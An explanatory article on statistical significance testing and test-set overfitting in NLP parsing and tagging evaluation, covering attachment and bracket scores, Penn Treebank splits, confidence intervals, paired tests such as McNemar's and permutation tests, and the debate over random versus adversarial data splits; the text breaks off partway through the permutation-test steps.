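# Statistical significance testing and benchmark overfitting in neural parsing and NLP leaderboards

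## Parsers, treebanks and what a score difference can mean

A syntactic parser is a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, that is, which words belong together and which word depends on which. Natural language processing (NLP) researchers compare parsers by running them on the same sentences, which human annotators have already marked with the correct structure, and counting how much each parser gets right. For English, those sentences have mostly come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text best known for its Wall Street Journal articles. Scores on it have passed 95 out of 100, and competing parsers often differ by a tenth of a point or less.

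Researchers use significance testing to judge whether a small difference in scores would hold up on other sentences. Benchmark overfitting is a separate concern, that years of work aimed at one test set may have inflated parsers' scores on it. Neither problem is unique to parsing. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing large language models, notes that the evaluation literature still mostly reports scores without error bars.

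### One sentence, three scores

Take the sentence "Book me the flight through Houston", which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, use as their scoring example. In a dependency tree every word hangs from another word, its head, by a labeled relation, except for one word that serves as the root. A phrase-structure tree (also called a constituency tree) groups the words into nested phrases instead, and brackets are the usual way to write it:

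[S [VP Book [NP me] [NP [NP the flight] [PP through [NP Houston]]]]]

S stands for sentence, VP for verb phrase, NP for noun phrase and PP for prepositional phrase. Suppose a parser misreads the sentence as if it were built like "call me the boss", so that "me" becomes the subject of a small clause meaning "I am a flight". The resulting dependency parse looks like this.

| Word | Correct head and relation | Parser's head and relation |
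|---|---|---|
| Book | root | root |
| me | Book, indirect object | flight, subject |
| the | flight, determiner | flight, determiner |
| flight | Book, object | Book, clausal complement |
| through | Houston, case marker | Houston, case marker |
| Houston | flight, nominal modifier | flight, nominal modifier |

The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words with the right head. Only "me" has the wrong head, so UAS is 5/6, or 83.3 percent. The labeled attachment score (LAS) also requires the right relation, which "flight" lacks, so LAS is 4/6, or 66.7 percent.

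For brackets the standard measure is F1. Jurafsky and Martin's *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (2026) counts a bracket as correct if the reference tree has one with the same start, the same end and the same label. Precision P is the share of the parser's brackets that are correct, recall R is the share of the reference brackets that the parser found, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The misreading adds one bracket to the correct tree, an S around "me the flight through Houston":

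[S [VP Book [S [NP me] [NP [NP the flight] [PP through [NP Houston]]]]]]

The parser's output contains all seven reference brackets, so recall is 7/7. It has eight brackets in total, so precision is 7/8 and F1 is 93.3 percent. The same mistake lowers LAS by 33 points, UAS by 17 and F1 by 7, which is a reason not to compare score differences across the three measures.

On a full test set, scoring programs pool the counts over all sentences before dividing. Dependency scores for English commonly leave out punctuation, and many older F1 scores cover only sentences of up to 40 words. The Institute of Formal and Applied Linguistics (ÚFAL) in Prague says that most of the parsing literature uses this 40-word limit.

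A parser can also score high per word but much lower per sentence. *Stack-Pointer Networks for Dependency Parsing* (2018) reports a parser with a UAS of 95.87 that finds every head correctly in only 61.43 percent of sentences.

### The Penn Treebank and its fixed split

A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated with their syntactic structure. Linguists usually make one by correcting an existing parser's output by hand. Parsing researchers share a standard split of the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank. They train the parser on sections 2 to 21, compare versions and choose settings on section 22 (the development section), and report the final score on section 23 (the test section).

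*Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* (2023) reports 39,832 sentences in the training part and 2,416 in the test part. *Improving Constituency Parsing with Span Attention* (2020) puts the test part, section 23, at about 57,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), or about 23.5 per sentence. A difference of a tenth of a point of UAS is therefore at most 57 words, or roughly one word in every 42 sentences.

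"Section 23" does not always refer to the same test data. Bies, Mott and Warner revised the Journal trees in 2015, partly by program and partly by hand, and published them as *English News Text Treebank*. The organizers of CoNLL, a conference that ran a series of parsing competitions, used only 214 sentences of section 23 in 2007, while their 2009 test set had 2,399 sentences, according to ÚFAL.

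Dependency scores bring a further complication because the annotators of the Journal text drew phrase-structure trees, which software then converts to dependencies. *All Roads Lead to UD* (2019) notes that such conversions have dominated English dependency treebanking. *An Empirical Comparison of Parsing Methods for Stanford Dependencies* (Kong and Smith, 2014) describes a widely used converter. The converter first applies head rules to find the main word of each phrase, which yields pairs of head and dependent, and then uses hand-written patterns to label the relation in each pair.

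The converter's rules and patterns change. *Stanford Dependencies*, the Stanford NLP Group's documentation page for the converter, says the developers have improved the patterns "quite a bit" over the years and asks authors to state exactly which version they used. From version 3.5.2, the software produces a different scheme, Universal Dependencies, unless the user asks for the old one.

Changing the conversion moved one parser's score by 1.1 points. Kong and Smith trained MSTParser separately on two conversions and tested it on section 23 under each. It scored 91.97 UAS with an older set of rules (named after Yamada and Matsumoto) and 90.87 with Stanford Dependencies version 3.3.0. The sentences and the part-of-speech tagger were the same. Two versions of one converter presumably differ by less than two separate schemes do, but a smaller difference may still matter when the gap in question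 is a tenth of a point. The tagger also affects the score. In the same study, Full TurboParser went from 92.20 to 93.01 when its part-of-speech tags came from a different program.

### Leaderboards

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their score on a shared test set. Parsing researchers had a common metric for brackets as early as 1991 and the Penn Treebank from 1993, and from 2006 onward many teams parsed the same data in the CoNLL competitions. *Parsing (State of the art)*, a wiki page of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), lists parsers trained on sections 2 to 21 of the Penn Treebank with their scores on section 23, the highest of which is 92.1.

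This practice was attractive because researchers could show a new parser's merit in one row of a table without rerunning the old ones. But it also narrowed their attention. Kummerfeld and colleagues objected that researchers judged constituency parsers mainly by one number, F-score on section 23, which gives no linguistic information about the remaining errors.

A later table, NLP-progress' *Constituency parsing*, lists four parsers at the top with F1 scores of 96.40, 96.38, 96.34 and 96.33. All four build on XLNet, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. When the fourth-placed parser uses BERT, an earlier model of the same kind, it scores 95.84. This 0.49-point drop is seven times the difference between first and fourth place.

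### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

To ask whether 96.40 really beats 96.38 is to ask about sentences that neither parser has seen. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), written about language models, treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and the same idea works for sentences. The score on the sample is then an estimate of the score on the population. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays from one sample to the next. For an accuracy p̂ measured on n independent items it is

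SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

With 61.43 percent of 2,416 sentences entirely correct, the formula gives a standard error of just under one percentage point. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 59.5 to 63.4 percent. If we drew many samples and built an interval from each in this way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the population value.

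For UAS, the items are words, and there are many more of them. A parser at 96 percent on 57,000 words has a standard error of 0.08 points and an interval of plus or minus 0.16. These figures understate the uncertainty because words in a sentence are not independent. In the Houston example, a single misreading caused errors on two words. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends "clustered" standard errors for items that come in related groups, and these are normally larger. The formula does not apply to F1, which is a ratio of pooled counts, so researchers estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole sentences.

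A confidence interval also describes only one parser's score. Two parsers tend to make errors on the same hard sentences, so the difference between their scores varies less than either score does, and overlapping intervals do not show that the difference is due to chance. A paired test compares the parsers item by item on the same data, so it tests the difference directly.

Such a test starts from the null hypothesis that the two systems do not differ on the population from which the test data came. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose that exactly one of two parsers is entirely right on each of 30 sentences, parser A on 20 of them and parser B on the other 10. If the parsers were equally good, each of those sentences would be a coin flip. The chance of A getting 20 or more would be 0.049, and the chance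 of a split at least that uneven in either direction would be 0.099.

Researchers call a result statistically significant when p falls below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05. A's lead is significant if the researchers planned to test only whether A is better (a one-sided test), but not if they were testing for a difference in either direction (a two-sided test).

A p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability of that hypothesis. A p-value of 0.05 therefore does not mean that A is better with 95 percent probability. The p-value also does not measure the size of the advantage, because with enough sentences a trivial difference becomes significant.

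In 2012, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested how reliably p-values near 0.05 identify the better parser. They treated the 24,000 sentences of the Brown corpus, a collection of mixed American prose, as the entire population and repeatedly drew small test sets from it. Among comparisons with p between 0.04 and 0.06, the parser that scored higher on the test set was also better on the whole corpus 92 percent of the time. O'Connor (2018) presents this experiment to students in *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*.

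They then turned to real sections of the treebank, found 58 pairs of parsers with p in that same range on section 23, and checked whether the winner also won elsewhere. It did for 83 percent of pairs on section 22, 71 percent on section 24 and 48 percent on Brown. With only 58 pairs, those percentages are uncertain by about ten points either way, but 48 percent is still no better than chance. A p-value computed on newspaper text applies only to more text of the same kind.

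### How a gap can mislead

If parser A scores a tenth of a point above parser B on section 23 but is not actually better, three kinds of accident could explain the difference.

The test sentences may happen to suit A. For example, a construction that A handles well may be more common in section 23 than in other newspaper text. The standard errors and p-values described above account for this kind of chance, and a larger test set makes it less likely.

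Parser A may also have scored higher because its training run was lucky. A neural parser typically starts from random weights and is trained on sentences in random order. Both depend on a number called the random seed, so the same code and data produce a slightly different parser when the seed changes. *Stack-Pointer Networks for Dependency Parsing* reports averages over five runs, with a standard deviation on section 23 of 0.04 points for UAS and 0.49 points for the share of sentences with every head right. On a French test set of 416 sentences, the standard deviation of UAS was 0.20. Adding test sentences doesn't remove this variation between runs, because it only gives a more precise measurement of the same trained parser.

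The remaining possibility is that A was included in the comparison because of its score. Gaddy, Stern and Klein (2018), in *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?*, trained their parser ten times and got an average F1 of 92.22 on section 22, the development data. They then tested the run with the best section 22 score on section 23, where it scored 92.08. Because they chose the run on development data, 92.08 is a fair estimate for that one parser, though not for a typical run. If they had chosen the run by its section 23 score, that score would have been biased upward, an effect known as the winner's curse.

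Selection also happens across a field. Failed ideas go unpublished, and new papers build on whatever did well on the shared test set, which can lead to adaptive overfitting. An ordinary p-value does not account for tuning on test sets or for reusing a test set over many papers. O'Connor lists both among the problems that can be very significant but for which the field has no statistical model.

### Claims about models and claims about methods

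"Parser A beats parser B" can be a claim about two specific trained models or about the methods used to train them. A paired test on suitable sentences can support the claim about models, which is all someone needs when deciding which parser to install. The claim about methods is that training in A's way tends to give better parsers than training in B's way. Papers that propose a new architecture nearly always aim to make this broader claim. Supporting it requires several training runs of each method, on the same data and dependency conversion, with comparable effort spent on tuning both.

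The stack-pointer parser shows how much the two can differ. Its developers compared it with the deep biaffine parser, an influential design that Dozat and Manning published in 2017. They used the published score and also reimplemented the biaffine parser, adding the character-level word encoder that their own parser had and the original lacked. The scores on section 23 were as follows.

| Parser | UAS | LAS |
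|---|---|---|
| Deep biaffine, as published | 95.74 | 94.08 |
| Deep biaffine, rebuilt (mean of 5 runs) | 95.84 | 94.21 |
| Stack-pointer, full version (mean of 5 runs) | 95.87 | 94.19 |

The new architecture appears to gain 0.13 points of UAS over the published figure, but against the rebuilt baseline it gains only 0.03 and loses 0.02 points of LAS. Most of the apparent gain comes from the character encoder or some other detail of the rebuilding, and the runs cannot separate the two. On Chinese, the UAS gain shrinks from 1.29 points to 0.16 when measured against the rebuilt baseline. *Stack-Pointer Networks for Dependency Parsing* therefore describes its English attachment scores as "competitive" with the biaffine parser's, a weaker claim than the published figures alone would have suggested.

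## Choosing data for tuning and data for the final test

A parser's score is informative only if the sentences used to compute it played no part in building the parser. Researchers therefore split the data into three sets. They use the training set to learn the parser's weights, the numbers that the learning algorithm adjusts during training. They use the development set to choose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers) and to answer design questions, such as whether a new component helps. They use the test set only to score the finished parser, and make no decisions about its design or settings based on the result.

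If a team picks the best of thirty settings, the winner's curse inflates that setting's score on the data used to choose it. The test set still gives a fair score if the team chose on the development set, but a team that chose on the test set has no unused sentences left to correct the inflated score.

### Picking the stopping point

Researchers also use the development set to decide how long to train a neural parser. The learning algorithm makes many passes, or epochs, over the same training sentences, and after enough of them the network fits those sentences too closely and does worse on others. Researchers usually score the parser on the development set after every epoch and keep the version with the best score. Early stopping means ending the training once that score no longer improves.

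Van der Goot (2021) argues in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* that using the development set to pick the best epoch has changed how researchers use the test set. The learning rate stays fixed once chosen, but the epoch is chosen again in every run, so the development data have become part of training. Each development score is then the highest of perhaps fifty, which favors versions of a model whose scores vary more between epochs. Researchers who distrust these scores compare versions on the test set instead, so the test results start to influence the design.

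To check for this shift, van der Goot sampled 100 papers from the 2010 and 2020 ACL proceedings and counted how many new models each paper evaluated on test data. Half of the 2010 papers evaluated fewer than four, compared with a quarter of the 2020 papers. The count does not establish the cause of this trend. A single annotator did the counting and often had to infer which split a result came from. The 2010 papers also more often used data made for one study, where extra test runs matter less.

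The trend shortens the useful life of a test set. If researchers can evaluate on a test set N times before their design choices begin to fit its quirks, and the average paper uses m of those evaluations, the set lasts for N/m papers. Nobody knows N, but doubling m halves the number of papers.

Early stopping can also overstate how well systems work on languages with little data. Studies that simulate such a language may train on 100 or 500 examples and still use 1,000 for development, which a real project would be more likely to use for training. Kann, Cho and Bowman (2019), in *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, measured the effect on three word-level tasks. From each training run they kept two versions of the model, one with the best development score and one from an epoch fixed in advance by averaging the best epochs of other languages. On morphological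 inflection (producing "sat" from "sit" and "past tense"), the average accuracy over 103 languages was 51.3 percent with the development set and 50.0 percent without it. For Azeri, it was 64 percent with the development set and 46 percent without it. On transliteration, which converts names between scripts, the fixed epoch did slightly better.

### A separate tuning set

As a remedy, van der Goot proposes adding a fourth part to the data split, the tune set. The training program picks the best epoch on the tune set, the researchers compare versions on the development set, and they evaluate only the best version on the test set.

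Van der Goot tested this idea on nine Universal Dependencies treebanks with two parsers, UUParser and a version of the deep biaffine parser in the MaChAmp toolkit. The experiment left the official test sets unused and split the last 3,000 of the remaining sentences in each treebank into tune, development and test sets of 1,000 each. The conventional setup added the tune sentences to the training set and used the development set to choose both epochs and hyperparameters. The proposed setup used the tune sentences to choose epochs during the hyperparameter search and added them to the training set only for the final run.

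The two arrangements produced about equally good parsers. On average, the conventional one scored 0.13 points of LAS higher with MaChAmp and 0.07 higher with UUParser. The largest difference was 0.79 points, for UUParser on Ancient Greek, again in favor of the conventional arrangement. None of the eighteen differences was significant in a paired bootstrap test, which redraws the test sentences many times and recomputes the difference each time. The paper's conclusion reports a clear improvement for one of the parsers, but these figures do not support that claim.

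One should expect roughly a tie here, because the tune sentences return to the training set for the final run and the final parsers differ only in their hyperparameters. The case for a tune set depends on the development scores that researchers use along the way, and the evidence about those is suggestive. Without a tune set, test scores were lower than development scores by an average of 0.8 points for MaChAmp and 0.9 for UUParser. With one, they were higher by 0.5 and 1.4 points. But as van der Goot acknowledges, the final parsers in the tune-set setup had 1,000 more training sentences than the parsers that produced the development scores, so the extra data must explain part of the rise.

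The drawback is that every version in the search trains without the tune sentences, which matters most on a small treebank. For Universal Dependencies, van der Goot suggests using a third of the development set as the tune set instead and leaving the training set whole. On the Penn Treebank, this would mean using a third of section 22. Some parsing researchers reduce the amount of tuning by choosing settings on one dependency conversion of the treebank and reusing them on the others.

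### Six taggers on twenty random splits

Using a separate tune set slows overfitting to the test set, but it cannot undo the effect of a whole field using the same test set for years. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, asked how far the rankings from such a set can be trusted. They chose nine part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Each had been claimed to have the best published accuracy on the Wall Street Journal text. Three would not compile or run. The other six, published between 2000 and 2018, gave accuracies close to the published ones and ranked in the same order.

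The standard split for tagging differs from the one for parsing, with sections 0 to 18 used for training, 19 to 21 for tuning and 22 to 24 for the final test. On that test set, every difference between two taggers was significant by McNemar's test, which uses only the words that exactly one of the two gets right.

Gorman and Bedrick then randomly divided the sentences into 80 percent for training, 10 percent for development and 10 percent for testing. They did this twenty times, retraining and retesting all six taggers on each split. Running twenty tests makes a false positive more likely, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They also repeated the experiment on OntoNotes, which contains much of the same newspaper text with new annotation. The table lists the taggers in pairs, by rising accuracy on the standard split, and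 shows how often the second tagger in each pair was significantly better than the first.

| First and second tagger | Second tagger's lead on the standard split (points) | Penn Treebank, splits out of 20 | OntoNotes, splits out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.68 | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

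The Stanford tagger led LAPOS by about 170 words out of 129,654 on the standard test set, but this lead almost vanished on other splits. Stanford scored lower than LAPOS on two of the Penn Treebank splits and fourteen of the OntoNotes splits. The size of the original lead did not predict whether it would hold up, since NLP4J's smaller lead over Stanford held up on 19 splits.

Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford result is "overfit to the standard split", but their experiment cannot show why. Quirks of the test sections may have influenced the tagger's design, or the tagger may suit those sections by chance. Either way, the ranking does not hold on other sentences from the same newspaper, even though the difference on the standard test set was statistically significant.

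Parsing scores also depend on how the data is split. Çöltekin (2020), in *Verification, Reproduction and Replication of NLP Experiments*, retrained the UDPipe parser on ten random splits of each of 90 Universal Dependencies treebanks. The gap between the best and worst split averaged 2.25 points of LAS and reached 9.68 on one treebank. The published score, from the official split, was lower than all ten random-split scores for 53 treebanks, within their range for 33, and higher than all ten for 4. Çöltekin takes this as a sign that official splits underestimate the parser's accuracy.

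### Are random splits too easy?

The same numbers could mean that random splits overestimate the parser's accuracy. Çöltekin shuffled sentences without regard to document boundaries, so sentences from one article could land in both the training and the test set. Gorman and Bedrick noticed the effect in their own data. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article but only once in the test set, and shuffling makes such an imbalance unlikely. They thought this explained why all their taggers scored slightly higher on random splits.

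In their reply, *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) mainly argued that users care about text that does not exist yet, so a good split's score predicts the score on a fresh sample. They compared several ways of splitting the data on seven tasks. One put the longest sentences, about a tenth of the data, into the test set. Another, the adversarial split, aimed to make the test set as unlike the training set as possible. To build it, they picked a sentence at random, found its nearest neighbors by Wasserstein distance, and used that cluster as the test set.

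The fresh samples came from similar sources, such as tweets from a later day or news from another agency. To make tasks comparable, the scores are error reductions over a simple baseline,

r = (pₛ − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

where pₛ is the system's score and p_b the baseline's. A value of 0.8 means that the system removes 80 percent of the baseline's errors.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | Fresh sample |
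|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word from a sentence's encoding | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits were too optimistic on all six of these tasks and on the seventh, estimating translation quality. Adversarial splits came closer overall but were still too optimistic on four of the seven. The choice of test data also changed rankings. Removing the tagger's final layer, which scores whole sequences of tags, lowered its result from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it significantly, from 0.927 to 0.930, on the fresh sample.

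The tagging result is weaker evidence than the others. Its fresh sample was text from the Xinhua news agency, and Søgaard and colleagues concede that differences between annotators could explain the drop. They argue that the sample is the same kind of text because a simple classifier could tell it from Penn Treebank development data only 69 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the treebank's own test data. A reader interested only in *Wall Street Journal* sentences may still reject the sample. Much of the dispute is about which text the results should apply to, since Gorman and Bedrick were asking which tagger is better on one newspaper, and testing on a fresh sample from elsewhere addresses a wider question.

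Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, found a small advantage for random splits in ranking systems. They tested four models that divide words into meaningful parts ("avocado" + "s") in 19 languages. They first set aside a sample of words, then split the remainder either randomly or adversarially, and checked whether the models ranked in the same order on the evaluation part and on the sample. After they merged two near-identical orders, the rankings agreed in 91.5 percent of cases for random splits and 90.3 percent for adversarial ones. When they made the sample itself adversarial, agreement fell to 78.7 and 75.8 percent, and random splits overstated the models' F1 scores by an average of 0.15, compared with 0.09 for adversarial splits. Since every sample came from the same word list as the training data, these results are little evidence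 of how either split would perform on text from a new source.

### "Practically equivalent"

Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, compared the same six taggers again with a Bayesian method. Unlike either side's significance tests, it estimates the probability that one system is better and whether its lead is large enough to matter.

They began with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on others. Repeating it with twenty different shuffles gave 200 differences in score for each pair of taggers on each dataset. The 200 values are not independent, because the training sets overlap heavily. The statistical model therefore treats the differences on dataset i as normally distributed around a mean δᵢ and correlated with one another. It also assumes that the means of different datasets vary around an overall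 average:

δᵢ ~ t(δ₀, σ₀, ν)

Here t is a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails, δ₀ is the average difference across all datasets, σ₀ is the spread between datasets, and ν controls how common extreme datasets are.

Fitting the model yields a range of plausible values for these quantities, and the software draws 50,000 sets of values from that range. For each set, it calculates whether the most likely outcome on a new dataset is that the first tagger wins, the second wins, or the difference is too small to matter. The estimated probability of each outcome is the share of draws in which it is the most likely. Statisticians call the interval of negligible differences the region of practical equivalence, and Szymański and Gorman set its limit at about 0.2 points of per-word accuracy.

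For LAPOS and Stanford, the probability of practical equivalence was 82 percent. For Collins and LAPOS it was 62 percent, even though LAPOS had been significantly better on all twenty random splits of the Penn Treebank. The results are compatible, because a lead can be perfectly consistent and still be less than 0.2 points. Flair had an 80 percent chance of beating NLP4J. The final order for accuracy per word, with ≈ for practical equivalence, was

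TnT < Collins ≈ LAPOS ≈ Stanford < NLP4J < Flair

On words absent from the training data, however, Stanford had a 77 percent chance of beating LAPOS, a strength that the overall accuracy conceals.

These probabilities depend on two debatable choices. The first is to generalize to "a new dataset" from only two, both containing Wall Street Journal text. Søgaard and colleagues argue from their own results against assuming that such data are representative. The second is the limit of 0.2 points, which Szymański and Gorman took from earlier confidence intervals to keep the two studies comparable. With that limit, a gap of 0.1 points between two parsers would nearly always count as equivalence. They recommend basing the limit on something with practical meaning, such as how much human annotators disagree or how many errors a later program can tolerate.

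### How overlap changes the score

Research on morphological inflection splits the similarity of training and test data into parts, whereas the debate so far treats it as one quantity. A system for this task receives a lemma (the dictionary form of a word) and a set of grammatical features, and must produce the inflected form. Suppose the training set contains "see" with its present participle and "sit" with its past tense. If a test item is the past tense of "see", the pair is new, but the lemma and the features both appear in the training set. For the past tense of "eat", only the features appear there; for the infinitive of "sit", only the lemma does; and for the third person singular of "run", neither does.

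In *Morphological Inflection*, Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023) tested four systems on six languages and scored items separately by whether their lemmas and features were new. New features were the main obstacle. With the larger training sets, accuracy was about 50 points lower on items with new features than on items with familiar ones, while new lemmas changed it by less than 2 points.

A random split usually hides this difficulty. With the small training sets, about 80 percent of randomly drawn test items had familiar features, and average accuracy was 70 percent on those items and 34 percent on the rest. Those figures give an overall accuracy of about 63 percent. If only 49 percent of the items had familiar features, as in the splits that Kodner and colleagues built to control overlap, overall accuracy would be about 52 percent, a drop of about 11 points with no change in the system.

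Controlling overlap can also change how systems rank. On the overlap-controlled splits with little training data, a simple non-neural baseline beat all three neural systems in German, English and Spanish. However, one such split is not enough to rank systems reliably, because accuracy can vary widely between splits. With the larger training sets, it varied by 13 points on average across five overlap-controlled splits, compared with 4 points across five ordinary random splits.

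Researchers disagree about how much familiar lemmas matter. *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?* (2021) concluded that shared lemmas had made the task look easier than it was. *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection* (Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty, 2022) put no lemma in both the training and test data, and reported losses of about 10 points for languages with plenty of data and up to 95 points for languages with little. Kodner and colleagues could not reproduce a loss of that size and suggest that uncontrolled features may have contributed to it. *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That* (Payne and Kodner) used a newer splitting algorithm and measured an average drop of 11 percent.

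In parsing, the equivalent question is whether a test sentence's tree has the same shape as a tree in the training set. Søgaard found in 2020 that this overlap partly explains why some treebanks are easier to parse than others, as *The Fragility of Multi-Treebank Parsing Evaluation* (2022) recounts. *Revisiting the Effects of Leakage on Dependency Parsing* (2022) reproduced the effect for unlabeled tree shapes, but found that it weakened as the comparison included more of the labels on words and relations. Unrelated sentences can share an unlabeled shape, so it is doubtful that seeing one helps a parser with another.

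### Matching the split to the claim

A standard split allows direct comparison with published scores because everyone has used the same sentences. With a suitable significance test, it supports the claim that one trained parser beats another on text of that kind, provided that earlier results on the test set have not influenced the design of either. Using several random splits supports the claim that a ranking does not depend on one division of the data. Shuffling whole documents instead of sentences would make the results better reflect performance on new articles. However, every system must be retrained for every split, and Gorman and Bedrick warn that many researchers would lack the resources to do this even for Flair.

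A deliberately different test set measures how a particular kind of change, such as longer sentences or unfamiliar grammatical features, affects a system's performance. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) makes such test sets easy to create with a software library that offers 31 ways of splitting a dataset. In its trials on finding names in text, the hardest split lowered F1 by 14.1 points compared with a random split.

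A test set that differs from the training set is not necessarily harder, though. On a collection of film-review sentences, one of the library's methods produced training and test sets that a classifier could tell apart almost perfectly, yet the tested system's accuracy did not fall at all. The method had separated short sentences from long ones, and the system handled both about equally well. Larson and Shah therefore advise using more than one method and reporting how the training and test sets differ.

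Søgaard and colleagues prefer several independent test sets to dividing one dataset in any way, and recommend biased splits when new data are unavailable. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) take a less categorical position in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*. After reviewing 257 papers on evaluation, they concluded that the split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation, with no single right answer. They also examined the submission checklists for ACL venues and for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Both checklists request details of the split, and the ACL's also discourages tuning on held-out data, but neither has an item on the choice between random and adversarial test data. A parsing paper can meet the request for details by listing sections 2 to 21, 22 and 23, without specifying what kind of new text its result should apply to.

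## Testing one difference between two systems

Suppose parser A scores 0.14 points higher than parser B on the same test set. The tests in this section treat both trained parsers as fixed, so they do not cover variation between training runs. The right test depends on the score used and on whether words, sentences or whole documents count as independent observations. The score matters because LAS is a simple average over words and F1 is not.

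### Why the comparison must be paired

How much a difference in scores varies from one test set to the next depends on whether the two scores rise and fall together. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between them, the standard error of the difference, s_d, is given by

s_d² = s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂

The correlation r is positive when both systems tend to do poorly on the same items. A test that ignores the pairing effectively sets r to zero, so it overestimates s_d when r is positive. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, pointed out that several common tests make this assumption, including the two-sample t-test, the usual test for a difference between two proportions, and the chi-squared test on a table of counts.

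Yeh checked the assumption on a test set with 748 grammatical relations, such as subjects, objects and modifiers, scoring each system 1 for every relation it found and 0 for every one it missed. Two systems that used different learning methods had a correlation of −0.05 on one subset of the relations and between 0.29 and 0.53 on nine others, with a median of 0.38. Variants of a single system were more alike, with positive correlations in all 40 comparisons and correlations of at least 0.50 in 37 of them.

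If the two standard errors are equal, assuming independence inflates s_d by a factor of 1/√(1 − r). The factor is 1.27 for a correlation of 0.38, 1.41 for 0.50 and 2.24 for 0.80. The gap between the systems must be larger by the same factor to reach significance, so unpaired tests tend to miss real improvements, especially when researchers test a small change to their own system.

In one of Yeh's examples, 47 of the 95 modifier relations that the first method proposed were correct (49 percent), compared with 25 of 39 for the second (64 percent). The chi-squared test gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, while a test that accounted for the pairing gave one below 0.04.

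Simple paired tests, such as the matched-pair t-test, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test, start from the difference between the two systems on each item. They work for recall because both systems are scored against the same reference items. They do not work directly for precision, because its denominator is the number of items a system proposes, which differs between systems. F1 has the same problem because it includes precision. Yeh's solution was to shuffle the systems' outputs repeatedly and recompute the scores after each shuffle.

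### McNemar's test

McNemar's test suits scores that are averages of right-or-wrong outcomes, such as LAS. It works as follows.

1. For every word, record whether each parser got it right.
2. Count b, the number of words that only A got right, and c, the number that only B got right. Ignore all other words.
3. Compute z = (b − c) / √(b + c).
4. Find the two-sided p-value, p = 2(1 − Φ(|z|)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

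The words in step 2 that both parsers got right, or both got wrong, say nothing about which parser is better. Many researchers use a version with a continuity correction, which allows for the fact that counts are whole numbers while the normal curve is smooth. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives it as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In the earlier example, where parser A was right on 20 of 30 disputed sentences, the exact two-sided p-value was 0.099. The corrected formula gives 0.100, but the uncorrected one gives 0.068. When there are few disagreements, it is safer to compute the p-value exactly by treating each one as a coin flip. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), a paper on communication between language models, used the exact version because some of its counts were small.

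On a test set of 50,000 words, a gap of 0.14 points of LAS is 70 words, so b − c = 70. The p-value also depends on b + c, the number of words on which exactly one parser is right.

| b + c | b | c | z | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 535 | 465 | 2.21 | 0.03 |
| 1,500 | 785 | 715 | 1.81 | 0.07 |

The same gap is significant in the first case but not in the second. It stops being significant at about 1,275 disagreements, where z falls to 1.96. Someone who knows only the two LAS scores cannot tell which case applies. An unpaired test would not distinguish the cases either, since it gives a p-value of about 0.31 in both if the parsers each score about 95 percent.

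Choi, Tetreault and Stent (2015), in *It Depends*, applied McNemar's test to ten dependency parsers on 216,313 words from OntoNotes. The smallest LAS gap significant at the 0.01 level was 0.16 points, between Mate and ClearNLP. Gaps of up to 0.09 points were not significant.

The formula can also reveal mistakes in published results. Choi and colleagues list the UAS difference between the Turbo and Redshift parsers as not significant, although the two scored 91.50 and 91.01, a gap of about 1,060 words. Even if the parsers never made a mistake on the same word, they would have disagreed on only about 37,800 words, which makes z at least 5.4. Choi and colleagues probably meant to list Turbo and RBG, whose scores differ by 0.05 points.

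### Permutation tests

A permutation test works for any score, including F1. If two parsers are interchangeable, it does not matter which one produced which output, so randomly swapping their outputs for individual sentences shows what score differences chance alone would produce.

1. Compute the observed difference δ between the two parsers' scores.
2. For each test sentence, flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, swap the two parsers' outputs for that sentence.
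3. Recompute both scores and their difference, δ*.
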